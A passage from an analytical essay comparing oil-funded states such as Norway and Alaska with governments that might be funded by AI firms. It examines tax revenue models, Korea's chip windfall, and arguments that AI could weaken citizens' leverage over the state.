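One explanation is that Norway was already a well-run democracy when it found oil in 1969. It had had parliamentary government since 1884 and universal suffrage since 1913. Its officials had spent decades negotiating with foreign investors who wanted to use its waterfalls for power. In *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997), the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl contrasts Norway with Venezuela, Iran, Nigeria, Algeria and Indonesia, which were still building their states when the oil money arrived. Officials there grew used to solving problems by spending, and businesses came to depend on state money.

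The economists Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik give a more formal version in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006). In their model, business people either produce something or compete for a share of the resource money, for example through bribery or political connections. Suppose a producer earns 50 from production and someone who chases oil money gets 100. Good institutions let producers have a fraction λ of what the others get. Producing then pays better if

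50 + 100λ > 100,

or when λ is above 0.5. If there is twice as much oil money to chase, λ has to be above 0.75. A country with more oil therefore needs better institutions to keep people in productive work.

In a study of 87 countries, Mehlum and colleagues found that dependence on resources slowed growth between 1965 and 1990 unless a country's institutions scored above about 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 15 countries scored that high. Norway fits this pattern well. But the ratings date from the 1980s, by which time resource money could already have damaged institutions in some of these countries. The study also measures growth, so it offers only indirect support for a claim about democracy.

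The idea that democracy came first is also consistent with Wiens's argument and with the fact that there is only weak evidence that oil harms established democracies. It does not explain what Norwegian institutions did to prevent harm.

A second explanation is that the fund and the spending rule limit politicians' access to oil money. In 2026 the state expected 721 billion kroner from petroleum, plus 428 billion in interest and dividends earned by the fund. Together these make up 40 per cent of state revenue if the fund's income is counted, which is Luciani's threshold for an allocation state. But more than half of the money stays in the fund, where politicians cannot use it to win support.

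Governments that might have been expected to drop the rule have also kept it. The right-wing Progress Party had argued for years for using more of the fund, but its own finance minister, Siv Jensen, proposed the cut from 4 to 3 per cent, as NewsinEnglish.no noted at the time.

But the rules came too late to explain why democracy survived the first decades of oil. Norway began producing oil in 1971, set up the fund in 1990, first paid money into it in 1996 and adopted the spending rule in 2001. The spending rule is also only a guideline, and a majority in parliament could abandon it. It probably does more to explain why Norway saved so much than why its government still answers to voters.

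The third explanation is that Norwegians never stopped paying for their government. They pay income tax, a 25 per cent value added tax on most goods and, if their net assets exceed 1.9 million kroner (The Local, *Cheaper transport and dental care*, 2025), a wealth tax. The public broadcaster NRK offers readers an itemised receipt for their taxes, which the state does not give them, according to Vigsnæs (2024) in *Er det dette skattepengane mine går til?*. In the version for the 2027 budget, one example taxpayer pays the state 78,654 kroner in income tax, of which 6,593 goes to defence.

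Norway's government never stopped needing taxpayers, and it could not easily do without them now. If that is why it remained accountable, Norway is not a counterexample to fiscal contract theory. To pay for 2026 spending without mainland taxes, the government would have to take about 2,033 billion kroner a year from the fund. At a real return of 3 per cent, the fund would run out in about 13 years, or in about 23 if oil money kept coming in at the 2026 rate. To cover the cost permanently, the fund would have to be more than three times as large.

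However, the state needs taxes partly because parliament has chosen to lock most of the oil money away, much as the English Parliament kept William short of money after 1688. Norway's parliament could do this only because it was already powerful. The first and third explanations are therefore more compatible than they seem, and we cannot tell from Norway alone whether its democracy would have survived low taxes.

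High taxes have not given every taxpayer more influence. Owners of mobile assets can leave, and some very rich Norwegians moved to Switzerland after the government raised the wealth tax in 2022. The government tightened the tax on gains that people take with them when they leave, rather than offering the rich better terms.

### Norwegian disputes over spending and waste

The rule sets spending as a percentage of the fund, so when the stock market rises, the government can spend more without raising taxes. The fund more than doubled in value between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026. Underlying use of fund money rose from 9.9 per cent of the mainland economy in 2024 to 12.6 per cent in 2026, partly to support Ukraine.

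The finance ministry warns that the budget has become more vulnerable to a lasting fall in the fund's value. If the fund lost 30 per cent of its value, spending the same percentage of it would leave a budget gap of about 174 billion kroner a year, or 8 per cent of non-oil spending. Under the guideline, the government could close such a gap over several years, but it would eventually have to raise taxes or cut services.

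Parliament argues over these sums every year. In December 2025 a standoff over the budget nearly brought down Jonas Gahr Støre's government (Solsvik and Fouche, *Norway government secures budget backing, preventing cabinet fall*, 2025). For 2027 the government proposed to use 608.4 billion kroner of fund money, or 2.7 per cent of the fund (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). Labour and the parties it negotiated with then added 7.4 billion. Their agreement includes cheaper diesel, monthly transport passes for 499 kroner and dental care for people over 75 (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026). The parties also halved a planned cut in the national insurance contribution, a tax on income, which will raise almost 2.5 billion more than the full cut would have. Even with 22,000 billion kroner in the fund, they needed more tax revenue to pay for everything they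 had agreed on.

Some critics think the money has made politicians careless. In *Landet som ble for rikt* ("The Country That Became Too Rich", 2025), the economist Martin Bech Holte blames oil wealth for wasteful projects and weak productivity growth, though other economists have disputed the book's use of figures. Critics can point to the 21.5 billion kroner that the government expected to spend in 2026 on helping households with electricity bills, including those for holiday homes. In May 2026 the government also proposed to give up a ship tunnel through the Stad peninsula that politicians had promoted for years. This would save 8.6 billion kroner over time, and the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said the country must be prepared to reject projects that cost too much.

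Voters may well approve of some of this spending, so it is poor evidence that they have lost control of the government. It suggests a different risk, that a democracy with a lot of outside income will respond to voters who want benefits and have little reason to ask what they cost.

### Alaska's dividend

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska $900 million, several times the state's annual budget, for drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay. The state spent the money within a few years, and many Alaskans considered it wasted. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of royalties and similar mineral income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend what the fund earns but not its principal. The fund held more than $80 billion by mid-2025.

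In 1980 Alaska's legislature abolished the personal income tax and created a dividend for residents. The first version paid long-term residents more than newcomers, and the US Supreme Court struck it down, so in 1982 the state paid everyone the same $1,000. For the next three decades the state used a formula that paid residents roughly half of what the Alaska Permanent Fund earned in an average year.

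Governor Jay Hammond, who championed the dividend, hoped that people who received a yearly cheque would stop politicians from raiding the fund. He was much less enthusiastic about ending the income tax, and later regretted doing so, because he thought people who paid no tax would pay less attention to how the state spent its money.

| Year | Dividend per person |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
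| 2019 | $1,606 |
| 2020 | $992 |
| 2022 | $3,284, including $662 for energy costs |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702, including $298 for energy costs |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

For a long time the dividend was almost impossible to cut. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. About 83 per cent said no. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, the state ran deficits of more than $3 billion a year and used up most of its other savings. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend. The state supreme court upheld the veto, ruling that dividends have to compete for money like any other spending. In 2017 the state House passed a new income tax, but the Senate rejected it.

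Since 2018 Alaska has taken about 5 per cent of the Permanent Fund's average value each year, and this now supplies more than half of the state's general revenue. The law does not set how much of this money should go to dividends, so legislators argue over the amount every year. More than 600,000 people receive the dividend, so each extra $1,000 per person costs over $600 million, about a tenth of general revenue.

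Cutting the dividend affects residents in much the same way as taxing each of them, children included, by the same amount. If the state pays $1,000 less per person, a family of four with an income of $40,000 loses a tenth of it, while a family of four with $400,000 loses 1 per cent. An income tax could raise the same amount while taking much less from poor families, and it would also tax people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere. High earners therefore have good reason to prefer a smaller dividend to an income tax.

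### Guarding the cheque or guarding the fund

Alaskans have defended the dividend. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full amount and pay back what people had lost. Martin's work on loss aversion would predict this, since people had come to expect the money each autumn. It also fits the games in Uganda in which players demanded more from a leader once they heard that part of the oil money was their share.

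It is less clear that they have defended the fund. The Canadian province of Alberta set up a similar fund in the same year, but without a regular dividend. It stopped paying in oil money in 1987, spent most of the earnings and ended up with a far smaller fund. Supporters of the dividend see this as evidence that Hammond was right. But Alberta's fund also lacked the constitutional protection of Alaska's, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether the dividend or the protection mattered. Since 2016, the demand for full dividends has sometimes threatened Alaska's fund, because paying them without new taxes or deep cuts would mean taking out more than the 5 per cent.

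Competition with the dividend has hurt Alaska's public services, but some citizens have defended them. In 2019 Governor Dunleavy vetoed about $130 million for the University of Alaska, roughly 41 per cent of its state funding, while trying to pay a dividend of about $3,000. Alaskans protested, opponents began a recall campaign, and he settled for a cut of $70 million over three years. In 2025 legislators raised school funding over his vetoes and set the dividend at $1,000, when the old formula would have given about $3,800.

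Without an income tax, Alaska's government has less reason to want new industry. If a new factory brings a thousand workers to Anchorage, the state has to pay for more schooling and more dividends but collects no income tax from the workers. Alaskan economists call this the "Alaska disconnect", and it makes Alaska a small version of Luciani's allocation state.

Alaska's dependence on oil money also gives a few large companies a large stake in state politics. In 2006, while legislators were setting oil taxes, executives of the oil services firm VECO bribed several of them to keep the taxes low. Federal investigators exposed the scheme, and the legislature raised the taxes the following year. Voters narrowly kept an oil tax cut in a 2014 referendum and rejected an increase in 2020. The oil companies spent heavily on both campaigns.

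### What two successes can prove

Norway shows that a government with large rents can still answer to its citizens, but it cannot show how often democracy would survive. People cite Norway and Alaska because things turned out fairly well there, and both had working elections before the oil money arrived.

Neither Norway nor Alaska shows what happens when citizens contribute almost nothing to their government. Norwegians still pay for most of their government. Alaskans pay their state very little, but they pay federal income tax, and many also pay local property or sales taxes. An Alaskan governor who wanted to cancel an election would face federal courts and a federal government that does not depend on Alaskan oil.

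The Pacific island of Nauru came closer than Norway or Alaska to governing without its citizens' taxes. It lived on phosphate mining after independence in 1968 and had no income tax until 2014. Its elected parliament survived and often replaced governments, but those governments lost most of the phosphate fund through overspending and bad investments. Nauru has only about 12,000 people, so voters can know their politicians personally, which makes it a doubtful guide to large countries.

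## How much public revenue could come from AI firms

Most firms that train AI models, such as OpenAI, still lose money, so they have little profit to tax. The first large gains in public revenue from the AI boom have gone to places that supply its hardware. South Korea is a notable example because Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make the memory chips that AI data centres need.

### South Korea's chip windfall

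In 2025 Samsung paid 2.84 trillion won in corporate tax and SK hynix paid 5.63 trillion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *With AI Boom, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix Paid 8.5 Trillion Won*. Together they paid about $6 billion, which was a tenth of South Korea's corporate tax revenue and about 2 per cent of its national tax revenue.

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix paid 11.2 trillion won in corporate tax in the first half of 2026, when their operating profits came to 245 trillion won (The Korea Times, *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1*). The tax was small relative to those profits mainly because it lags behind them. Korean companies make an advance payment each August and settle the rest the following March (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 상반기 법인세 11.2조…역대 두번째*), so the 11.2 trillion won mostly reflected profits from 2025. Tax credits for research and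 domestic factories also reduce the bill.

In March 2026 analysts expected the two firms to earn about 200 trillion won that year. By September the finance ministry expected 638 trillion, seven times the 2025 figure and roughly a quarter of Korea's 2025 GDP. Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026) reported that the ministry also expected total tax revenue to rise from 373.9 trillion to 478.6 trillion, including 136.4 trillion from corporate tax.

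A presidential adviser estimated that corporate tax would raise about 200 trillion won or more in 2027, according to Financial News' *Cheong Wa Dae* (2026). That amount would be about 24 per cent of the 820.9 trillion won the government proposed to spend, but it comes from every company in the country, not just the chipmakers.

The chipmakers' past payments allow a rough estimate of their own share. They paid about 15.5 trillion won in the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, or 17 per cent of their 2025 profits. At the same rate, profits of 638 trillion won would bring in about 109 trillion, or 13 per cent of the 2027 budget. Korea would therefore still be far from having an AI-funded government, even with one of the largest corporate windfalls in history.

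The boom has also increased the tax that workers pay. SK hynix gave its staff bonuses worth 2,964 per cent of base salary, and the finance ministry expects income tax revenue to rise by 16.9 per cent in 2026, partly because of such bonuses. According to figures in Xinhua's *S. Korea's national tax revenue rises through September* (2026), corporate tax accounted for only a little over half of the 95.4 trillion won rise in tax revenue in the first nine months of the year. So far, AI has increased Korea's revenue from companies without reducing its revenue from wages.

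### The citizen dividend and the stock market

On 11 May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the South Korean president's policy chief, proposed on Facebook that the country return part of the gains from AI to all its people as a "citizen dividend". Kim argued that the whole nation had built the industrial base behind those gains over half a century, and cited Norway's oil fund as a model.

Korea's main share index fell as much as 5.1 per cent the next day. It recovered some of the loss after Kim explained that he wanted to use extra revenue from existing taxes, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026). The president's office called the post a personal opinion, as Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) reported. An opposition politician called the idea socialist and asked where companies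 would find the money to invest when the boom ended.

Investors were also worried about a labour dispute at Samsung, so the proposal was probably not the only reason for the fall. But the episode shows how investors can put pressure on a government that wants a larger share of AI profits. A chip factory is very hard to move, but its shares are what Bates and Lien would call a mobile asset, because shareholders can sell them within seconds, and the government finds out the same day. However, investors seem to have objected to the possibility of a new levy, and they were partly reassured when they heard that the government only meant to spend tax it would collect anyway.

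The South Korean government then planned a Future Fund for young people, new industries, education and poorer regions. In August it expected the fund to hold at least 100 trillion won, according to *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* (Jun, 2026). By December it expected 201.5 trillion won, about $150 billion.

Most of it, 158.5 trillion won, is what the budget ministry calls windfall revenue, meaning tax receipts above their long-term trend. The other main part is 39.2 trillion won of excess revenue, meaning receipts above the official forecast (The Korea Herald, *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr*, 2026). Both amounts depend on judgement. If the boom lasts, the trend will rise, and revenue that now counts as a windfall will look normal.

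The main opposition party wanted to use the money to repay debt. It accepted the fund in the final deal of 2 December, which lets the government change only 20 per cent of the fund's spending without parliament's approval, instead of the proposed 30 per cent. The law also allows the fund to use any surplus to redeem government bonds, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026).

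Korea's fund is much less like Norway's than Kim's comparison suggests. Norway's fund is worth about ten years of government spending, and politicians try to spend only its expected return. Korea's is worth about three months of spending, and the presidential adviser who gave the 2027 forecast compared it to a reservoir that the government can draw on when needed. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026) warns that the windfalls may disappear from 2029.

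### Ireland, Taiwan and Loudoun County

Ireland already depends on a few foreign companies more than Korea does on its chipmakers. In 2024 it collected about €28 billion in corporation tax, not counting back taxes from Apple that a European court had ordered it to recover. That was more than a quarter of its tax revenue. Ten companies paid 57 per cent of the corporation tax, and three of them paid an estimated 46 per cent.

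These are mostly American technology and drug companies, so only part of the money is related to AI. The Irish case is useful because many of the profits come from patents and software that the companies hold in Ireland but use everywhere. A company can move them to another country without closing an office. Ireland has set up two funds to save some of the revenue because it may not last.

Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC produces most of the world's advanced AI processors, has given some of its extra tax revenue to citizens in cash. In 2024 its tax revenue exceeded the budgeted amount by about NT$528 billion ($16 billion), thanks to company profits and a busy stock market. The opposition parties, which controlled the legislature, passed a payment of NT$10,000 (about $330) to every citizen over the cabinet's objections. Payments began in November 2025. Taiwan had made a similar payment of NT$6,000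 in 2023, but it did not promise regular income either time.

Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, can raise money from AI firms even if they make no profit, because it taxes the value of their buildings and the computers inside them. This brings in close to $900 million a year, nearly half of the county's property tax revenue. The county has used part of the money to cut the tax rate on homes from $1.285 per $100 of value in 2012 to $0.805 in 2025.

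A company owes tax on its equipment even if it loses money or records its profits abroad. But computers lose value within a few years, so Loudoun's revenue would fall if companies stopped replacing them or installed the replacements elsewhere. The tax also funds a county, which doesn't have to pay for an army or a pension system.

### What happens to revenue if AI replaces work

All four places gained from AI while most of their residents still had jobs, but projections for national governments usually start from the worry that AI will reduce the wages they tax. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organisation RAND, count all individual income tax and payroll tax, or 84 per cent of American federal revenue in 2024, as coming from labour. This is a little too high, because about a fifth of individual income tax falls on business and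 investment income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, calculate that labour's share is closer to three-quarters.

The two economists describe how the main source of revenue might change in two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. If s is labour's share of national income and τ is the tax rate on wages, wage taxes raise a share of national income equal to

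τ × s.

If the taxed share of national income, s, is 57 per cent, a 30 per cent tax raises about 17 per cent of national income. If s fell to 10 per cent, even a 50 per cent tax would raise only 5 per cent.

Consumption taxes would then have to raise most of the revenue. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Korinek and Lockwood, shows that a constant consumption tax of rate c has the same effect as taxing both wages and existing wealth at a rate of c/(1 + c). A 25 per cent tax on purchases therefore equals a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent tax on existing wealth. It keeps raising money even if wages disappear, because owners of capital pay it when they spend.

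In the second stage, AI systems run companies themselves and put most of what they earn into more data centres and power plants. Consumption taxes miss this output because nobody consumes it, so the government has to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of the problem, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which is often put at around 4 per cent. If, for illustration, this capital were worth five times national income, a 4 per cent tax would raise a fifth of national income. This is the only stage in which the government would clearly depend on AI for its revenue. It requires machines that can do essentially all valuable work, and Korinek and Lockwood do not say when it might arrive.

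Before then, tax revenue depends heavily on how much AI firms can charge. Price and Suresh compare monopoly pricing of AI with competition that pushes the price down to cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company pays a worker $100,000, on which the government collects $30,000. An AI firm with a monopoly replaces the worker, charges $90,000 and has almost no costs. At the American corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, the government gets about $19,000. If competition cuts the price to $5,000, the firm has hardly any profit to tax.

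In that last case customers save $95,000, so the country is no poorer, but the government loses nearly all of its $30,000. Some of the government's costs would also fall, but its debts would not, and Price and Suresh warn that falling prices would make those debts harder to repay. They estimate that with monopoly pricing, corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. Even if displaced workers found similar jobs, the disruption would affect the budget about as much as a recession.

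### Growth could help, depending on what governments spend

Other models give more optimistic estimates because in them AI makes the whole economy larger. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines a case in which AI raises American GDP by 35 per cent over 30 years and permanently displaces 6 per cent of workers. All the extra income goes to owners of capital, who pay an assumed 15 per cent tax on it.

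Official projections have federal debt rising from 101 to 175 per cent of GDP. Even with the shift from wages to profits, debt would end up lower than projected by 49 per cent of GDP. If well-paid workers shared the gains, the average tax rate on the gains would be about 26 per cent, and debt would be lower by 94 per cent of GDP.

These results depend on public spending growing more slowly than the economy. In a milder scenario, debt is lower than projected by 39 per cent of GDP. Lower spending as a share of GDP accounts for 30 of those percentage points, and higher revenue for only 2. If voters expected schools, health care and pensions to improve as the economy grew, most of that reduction would disappear.

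Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, test this for the European Union. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and another 2.5 per cent in public services, with an initial saving of 20 per cent on each task. The economy grows by about 12 per cent and wages rise slightly, but labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 percentage points. European countries tax labour at an average of 37 per cent and capital at 19.6 per cent, a gap of 17.4 points, so the government loses roughly

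4.5 × 0.174 ≈ 0.8

per cent of national income compared with what it would have collected had the labour share stayed the same.

If public services grow with demand, the deficit rises by 0.87 per cent of national income. If governments freeze services at their current level, the deficit falls by 1.54 per cent. Services could grow by 7.3 per cent without increasing the deficit, but people would want 11.3 per cent. This would strain public finances a little but not cause them to collapse. However, the model assumes that everyone who wants a job has one, so it leaves out the cost of unemployment.

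### Whether labour's share will fall that far

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues that the tax base is in little danger. According to its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, labour's share of income stayed mostly between 57 and 64 per cent from the 1950s to 2023, even as computers and the internet arrived. Displaced workers moved into new occupations, and ITIF expects the same to happen with AI.

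It also calculates how far labour's share of income would have to fall to reduce American tax revenue. The share would have to fall from 57 per cent to about 52 per cent within a year, and growth would make up the lost revenue the year after unless the share kept falling. For revenue to stay below its original level for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21 per cent.

ITIF's calculation uses a very high threshold for harm, because it counts only a fall in dollar revenue. Its figures imply growth of about 4.5 per cent a year, which must include inflation. By the tenth year the economy would be more than 50 per cent larger in dollars but revenue would be unchanged, so revenue would have fallen from about 17 to 11 per cent of GDP. Most governments would consider that a crisis well before labour's share fell to 21 per cent. However, ITIF also overestimates the loss, because it leaves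 out any extra tax on the profits that replace wages.

The historical argument is stronger than the calculation, at least for the next few years. Bastani and colleagues cite a fall of about 5 percentage points in labour's share of corporate income worldwide between 1975 and 2012, so the fall in their main scenario for AI is comparable to one that took almost four decades. Korea's experience also fits ITIF's view, since the boom has raised wages and bonuses along with profits.

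But earlier machines each did a limited range of tasks, and people moved into the work that machines could not do. If AI can also learn the new jobs, the past is a poor guide. ITIF may well be right about a period in which AI replaces some workers and helps others, but its evidence has little bearing on the economy that Korinek and Lockwood describe, in which almost no work is left that only people can do.

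### Profits that leave the country

A country could use AI heavily and still collect little tax from it if the owners are abroad. When Bastani and colleagues assume that foreigners own all the new capital and pay tax only in their own countries, the European deficit rises by 2.9 per cent of national income, even if governments freeze public services. If the owners pay tax where the capital is used, the deficit rises by 0.2 per cent of national income with frozen services and 0.8 per cent with growing ones.

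In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) models a Britain in which a foreign AI company charges British firms far more than its service costs to provide, and takes the difference out of the country as a licence fee. The fee comes to about 13 per cent of national output every year. British firms deduct it from their profits as a business cost, so Britain collects little corporation tax on it. The AI company's owner then uses the money to buy British assets.

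| Policy | Revenue from capital and AI (% of output) | Foreign share of Britain's capital in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary taxes only | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

A robot tax works poorly because competition keeps the profit on robots low, and the large profits go to whoever owns the AI model. A tax on licence fees or a levy on technology firms would reach those profits, but both would be hard to introduce. Treaties usually cap taxes on licence fees far below 30 per cent, and the United States has objected to other countries' levies on its technology firms.

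Wossnig chose the size of the fee as an illustration rather than estimating it from data. Competition between AI firms could make it much smaller, while a dominant firm could make it twice as large. The foreign owner also buys up Britain partly because the model allows no other use for the money. In reality, it could spend its pounds on British exports.

The simulation gives a very different result for a country that owns its AI firms, such as the United States. The profits stay in the country, foreign ownership does not rise, and the government can tax the owners if it chooses. Wealth is more unequal than in the British case because the people who gain most live in the country. In Britain's case, the profits might add to Ireland's tax revenue, since European customers of a firm like OpenAI often sign contracts with its Irish company.

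### How large AI profits would have to be

A simple calculation shows what it would take for AI firms to provide half of a government's revenue. If the government collects a share g of GDP and takes a share τ of AI profits, those profits must equal

0.5g/τ

as a share of GDP. For a government that collects 36 per cent of GDP, the results are as follows.

| Government's share of AI profits | AI profits needed (% of GDP) |
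|---|---|
| 15%, the international minimum tax for large multinationals | 120% |
| 25%, an ordinary corporate tax | 72% |
| 62.5%, the same tax plus half of what is left, as owner of half the shares | 29% |
| 78%, Norway's tax on oil profits | 23% |

Profits can exceed 100 per cent of GDP only in a country that attracts profits from elsewhere. At ordinary tax rates, AI firms would have to earn most of the national income to pay for half of the government. At Norway's oil tax rate, profits as large as those of Korea's chipmakers in 2026 would be about enough to cover that half. Whether AI can fund a government therefore depends on how much of the profit the state can take, as well as on how large the profit is.

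After the end of wage taxes, a country would start to resemble an oil state only if its AI firms earned enormous profits and its government took a large part of them. If wages shrank while profits went abroad or the government taxed them lightly, it would be short of money and would have to raise taxes on consumers, homeowners and the people who still had jobs. It would then need its citizens' money more than before, at a time when many of them had less to give.

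## Whether the comparison between oil and AI holds

Several writers have argued since 2025 that a government able to fund most of its spending by taxing AI firms would have even less reason than an oil state to answer to its citizens, because AI could also replace people as workers, soldiers and officials.

### The argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write that people keep a state working in their interests both explicitly, such as by voting, and implicitly, because the state cannot run without their work and cooperation. They think the implicit influence may matter more, although it is hard to notice because no state has ever been without it.

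A state that depends on taxes has reason to educate its citizens and keep them productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and come from the population they might have to repress. Judges and officials use discretion when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over much of what all these people do. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might find the law too complicated to use against the state.

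Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, are more concerned with how people would live. They expect AI to replace employees, starting with the most junior, until states and companies profit from AI and no longer gain by investing in people. They compare this with resource-rich states that neglect their citizens.

The economist Carvalho (2025) describes a similar outcome in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, as a catastrophic possibility rather than a forecast. Owners of capital have always needed workers, and European elites shared power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes threatened them and their factories. If machines could do the work and suppress the riots, elites could safely stop sharing power.

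The law professor Stephen Holmes makes a weaker assumption in *The AI curse*, an essay from August 2026. He argues that AI can weaken ordinary people's rights by making the powerful less dependent on them, even if it does not make them useless. In his account, people who live on a stipend from wealth they neither own nor govern have little to withhold, so their rights come to depend on the goodwill of the powerful.

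Together, these writers make a case that depends on five premises, though none of them relies equally on all five:

1. AI does so much of the work that taxes on wages can no longer pay for the government.
2. The government collects enough from AI firms to replace those taxes.
3. AI also replaces most of the soldiers, police and officials on whom the government relies.
4. Citizens control nothing else that the government or the AI firms need.
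5. A government that needs nothing from its citizens stops answering to them, even if it has held free elections for generations.

### Whether the government would have the money

Economists disagree about how far labour's share of income will fall, and it may not fall far enough for the comparison with oil to hold. Even if it does, the government might not be able to replace the lost revenue by taxing AI. Carvalho gives the example of a rich family that owns a car factory. The family sells cars and spends the profit on food, cooks and cleaners, and the government taxes the profit, the wages and the purchases. If the factory instead made robots that grew the family's food and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax.

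A government in that position would badly need tax revenue, and according to fiscal contract theory this should help taxpayers. People who had lost their wages would not benefit, because they would have no money to withhold. Bargaining power would pass to those who still had an income, and the government would be more like an early modern king short of cash than an oil monarch.

### How AI differs from oil

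| | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the owner move it? | No, the field stays where it is | Models and recorded profits can move quickly, but data centres cannot |
| Who usually owns it? | The state, in most big exporting countries | Private firms and their shareholders |
| Where are the customers? | Mostly abroad | At home and abroad |
| Who does the country's other work? | People, often foreigners | Perhaps AI |
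| How can it protect a ruler? | It pays for soldiers and police | It could replace some of them |
| What could end the income? | The oil runs out or its price falls | Competitors sell similar models for less |

Competition could prevent AI from producing much rent. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 suggested that advanced AI might need far less computing power than people had thought. Carvalho points out that if anyone could run the best AI cheaply, the leading firms would lose most of their market power. But governments might restrict who can develop such systems for security reasons, which would protect the leading firms from competition and keep AI scarce, much as OPEC limits the supply of oil.

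The differences in ownership and mobility matter most for who gains a say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI firm makes a profit of 100 in one country but could record it in another that taxes profits at 15 per cent. Moving the profit would cost 5, so the firm would keep 80. By Wiens's test, the firm can credibly threaten to leave if the first country's tax rate is above 20 per cent, a threat the owner of an oilfield can't make. To tax the firm at 30 per cent, the government would have to offer it something worth at least 10, such as cheap electricity, quick permits or looser safety rules.

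Carvalho expects the government to agree with AI firms to rely more on taxing companies and capital as income tax revenue falls. In return, the firms would get considerable power over how it spends the money. In Bates and Lien's terms, they would gain the influence that wage earners had lost.

Governments also have leverage over AI firms. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, note that a country that depends on AI firms may hesitate to regulate them in case they leave, but can also threaten to cut off their electricity. That threat works only on firms with data centres in the country. A government whose people use AI that runs abroad would have to threaten to block the service instead, and blocking it would also hurt the country's own businesses.

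Firms that cannot leave may try harder to influence the rules. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, a 2026 paper, argues that heavy investment in fixed assets has increased the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, meaning control over its own regulators. This fits Boucoyannis's view that when powerful people cannot escape a tax, they fight over how the ruler sets it. AI firms therefore have reasons to seek political influence whether or not they can move, and they have enough money to do it.

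A government funded by private AI firms might therefore resemble the Dutch Republic, which had to govern in its merchants' interest, more than Saudi Arabia. A government that owned its AI firms would be closer to an oil monarchy, because it would not have to bargain with citizens or shareholders.

### Soldiers, police and officials

A ruler can pay an army with oil money but cannot guarantee its loyalty. The Iranian monarchy fell in February 1979 after the shah's generals declared the army neutral. A ruler with autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would depend on far fewer people, which is the strongest reason to think AI could be worse for citizens than oil.

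Some evidence already suggests that AI makes repression easier. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that it helped them control unrest. But police officers still have to arrest the people the cameras identify, so the research is much weaker evidence that a government could do without people who might refuse an order.

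If AI made repression cheap, that would be dangerous even if AI firms paid no tax. The ruler in the earlier example could avoid giving the traders a council if he could afford enough inspectors. If AI did the inspectors' work cheaply, he would have no reason to set one up, even without oil. Keeping people in work and paying taxes would not protect them from a government that could easily force them to pay.

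In a democracy, the danger would come from a leader who wanted to ignore a court ruling or an election result. Today, that leader needs thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate. If AI systems did most of their work and obeyed whoever held office, the leader would need only a few people to cooperate. Laws about who can give those systems orders, and which orders they must refuse, might then matter more than where the government gets its money.

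### Whether people would be poor

Saudi Arabia and Oman live on oil, yet most of their citizens are well provided for. This counts against the assumption, made by some writers, that a government with no need for its citizens would leave them destitute. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, wrongly groups both countries with Venezuela as oil states where most citizens "live in abject poverty". Poverty has been widespread in Venezuela in recent years, but mainly since its oil income collapsed, so it is a poor example of what happens when a government has plenty of oil money.

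A government that lives on rents does not necessarily neglect its citizens. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

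Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers provide welfare when they fear that people will otherwise rebel. Oman's Sultan Qaboos, for example, faced a serious rebellion when he took power in 1970. If this explanation is right, citizens of an AI-funded autocracy could live well as long as their ruler feared them. Automated security forces would then threaten their living standards as well as their freedom, because the ruler would have less reason to fear them. Voters in a democracy could demand the same welfare without rebelling.

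### Customers and neighbours

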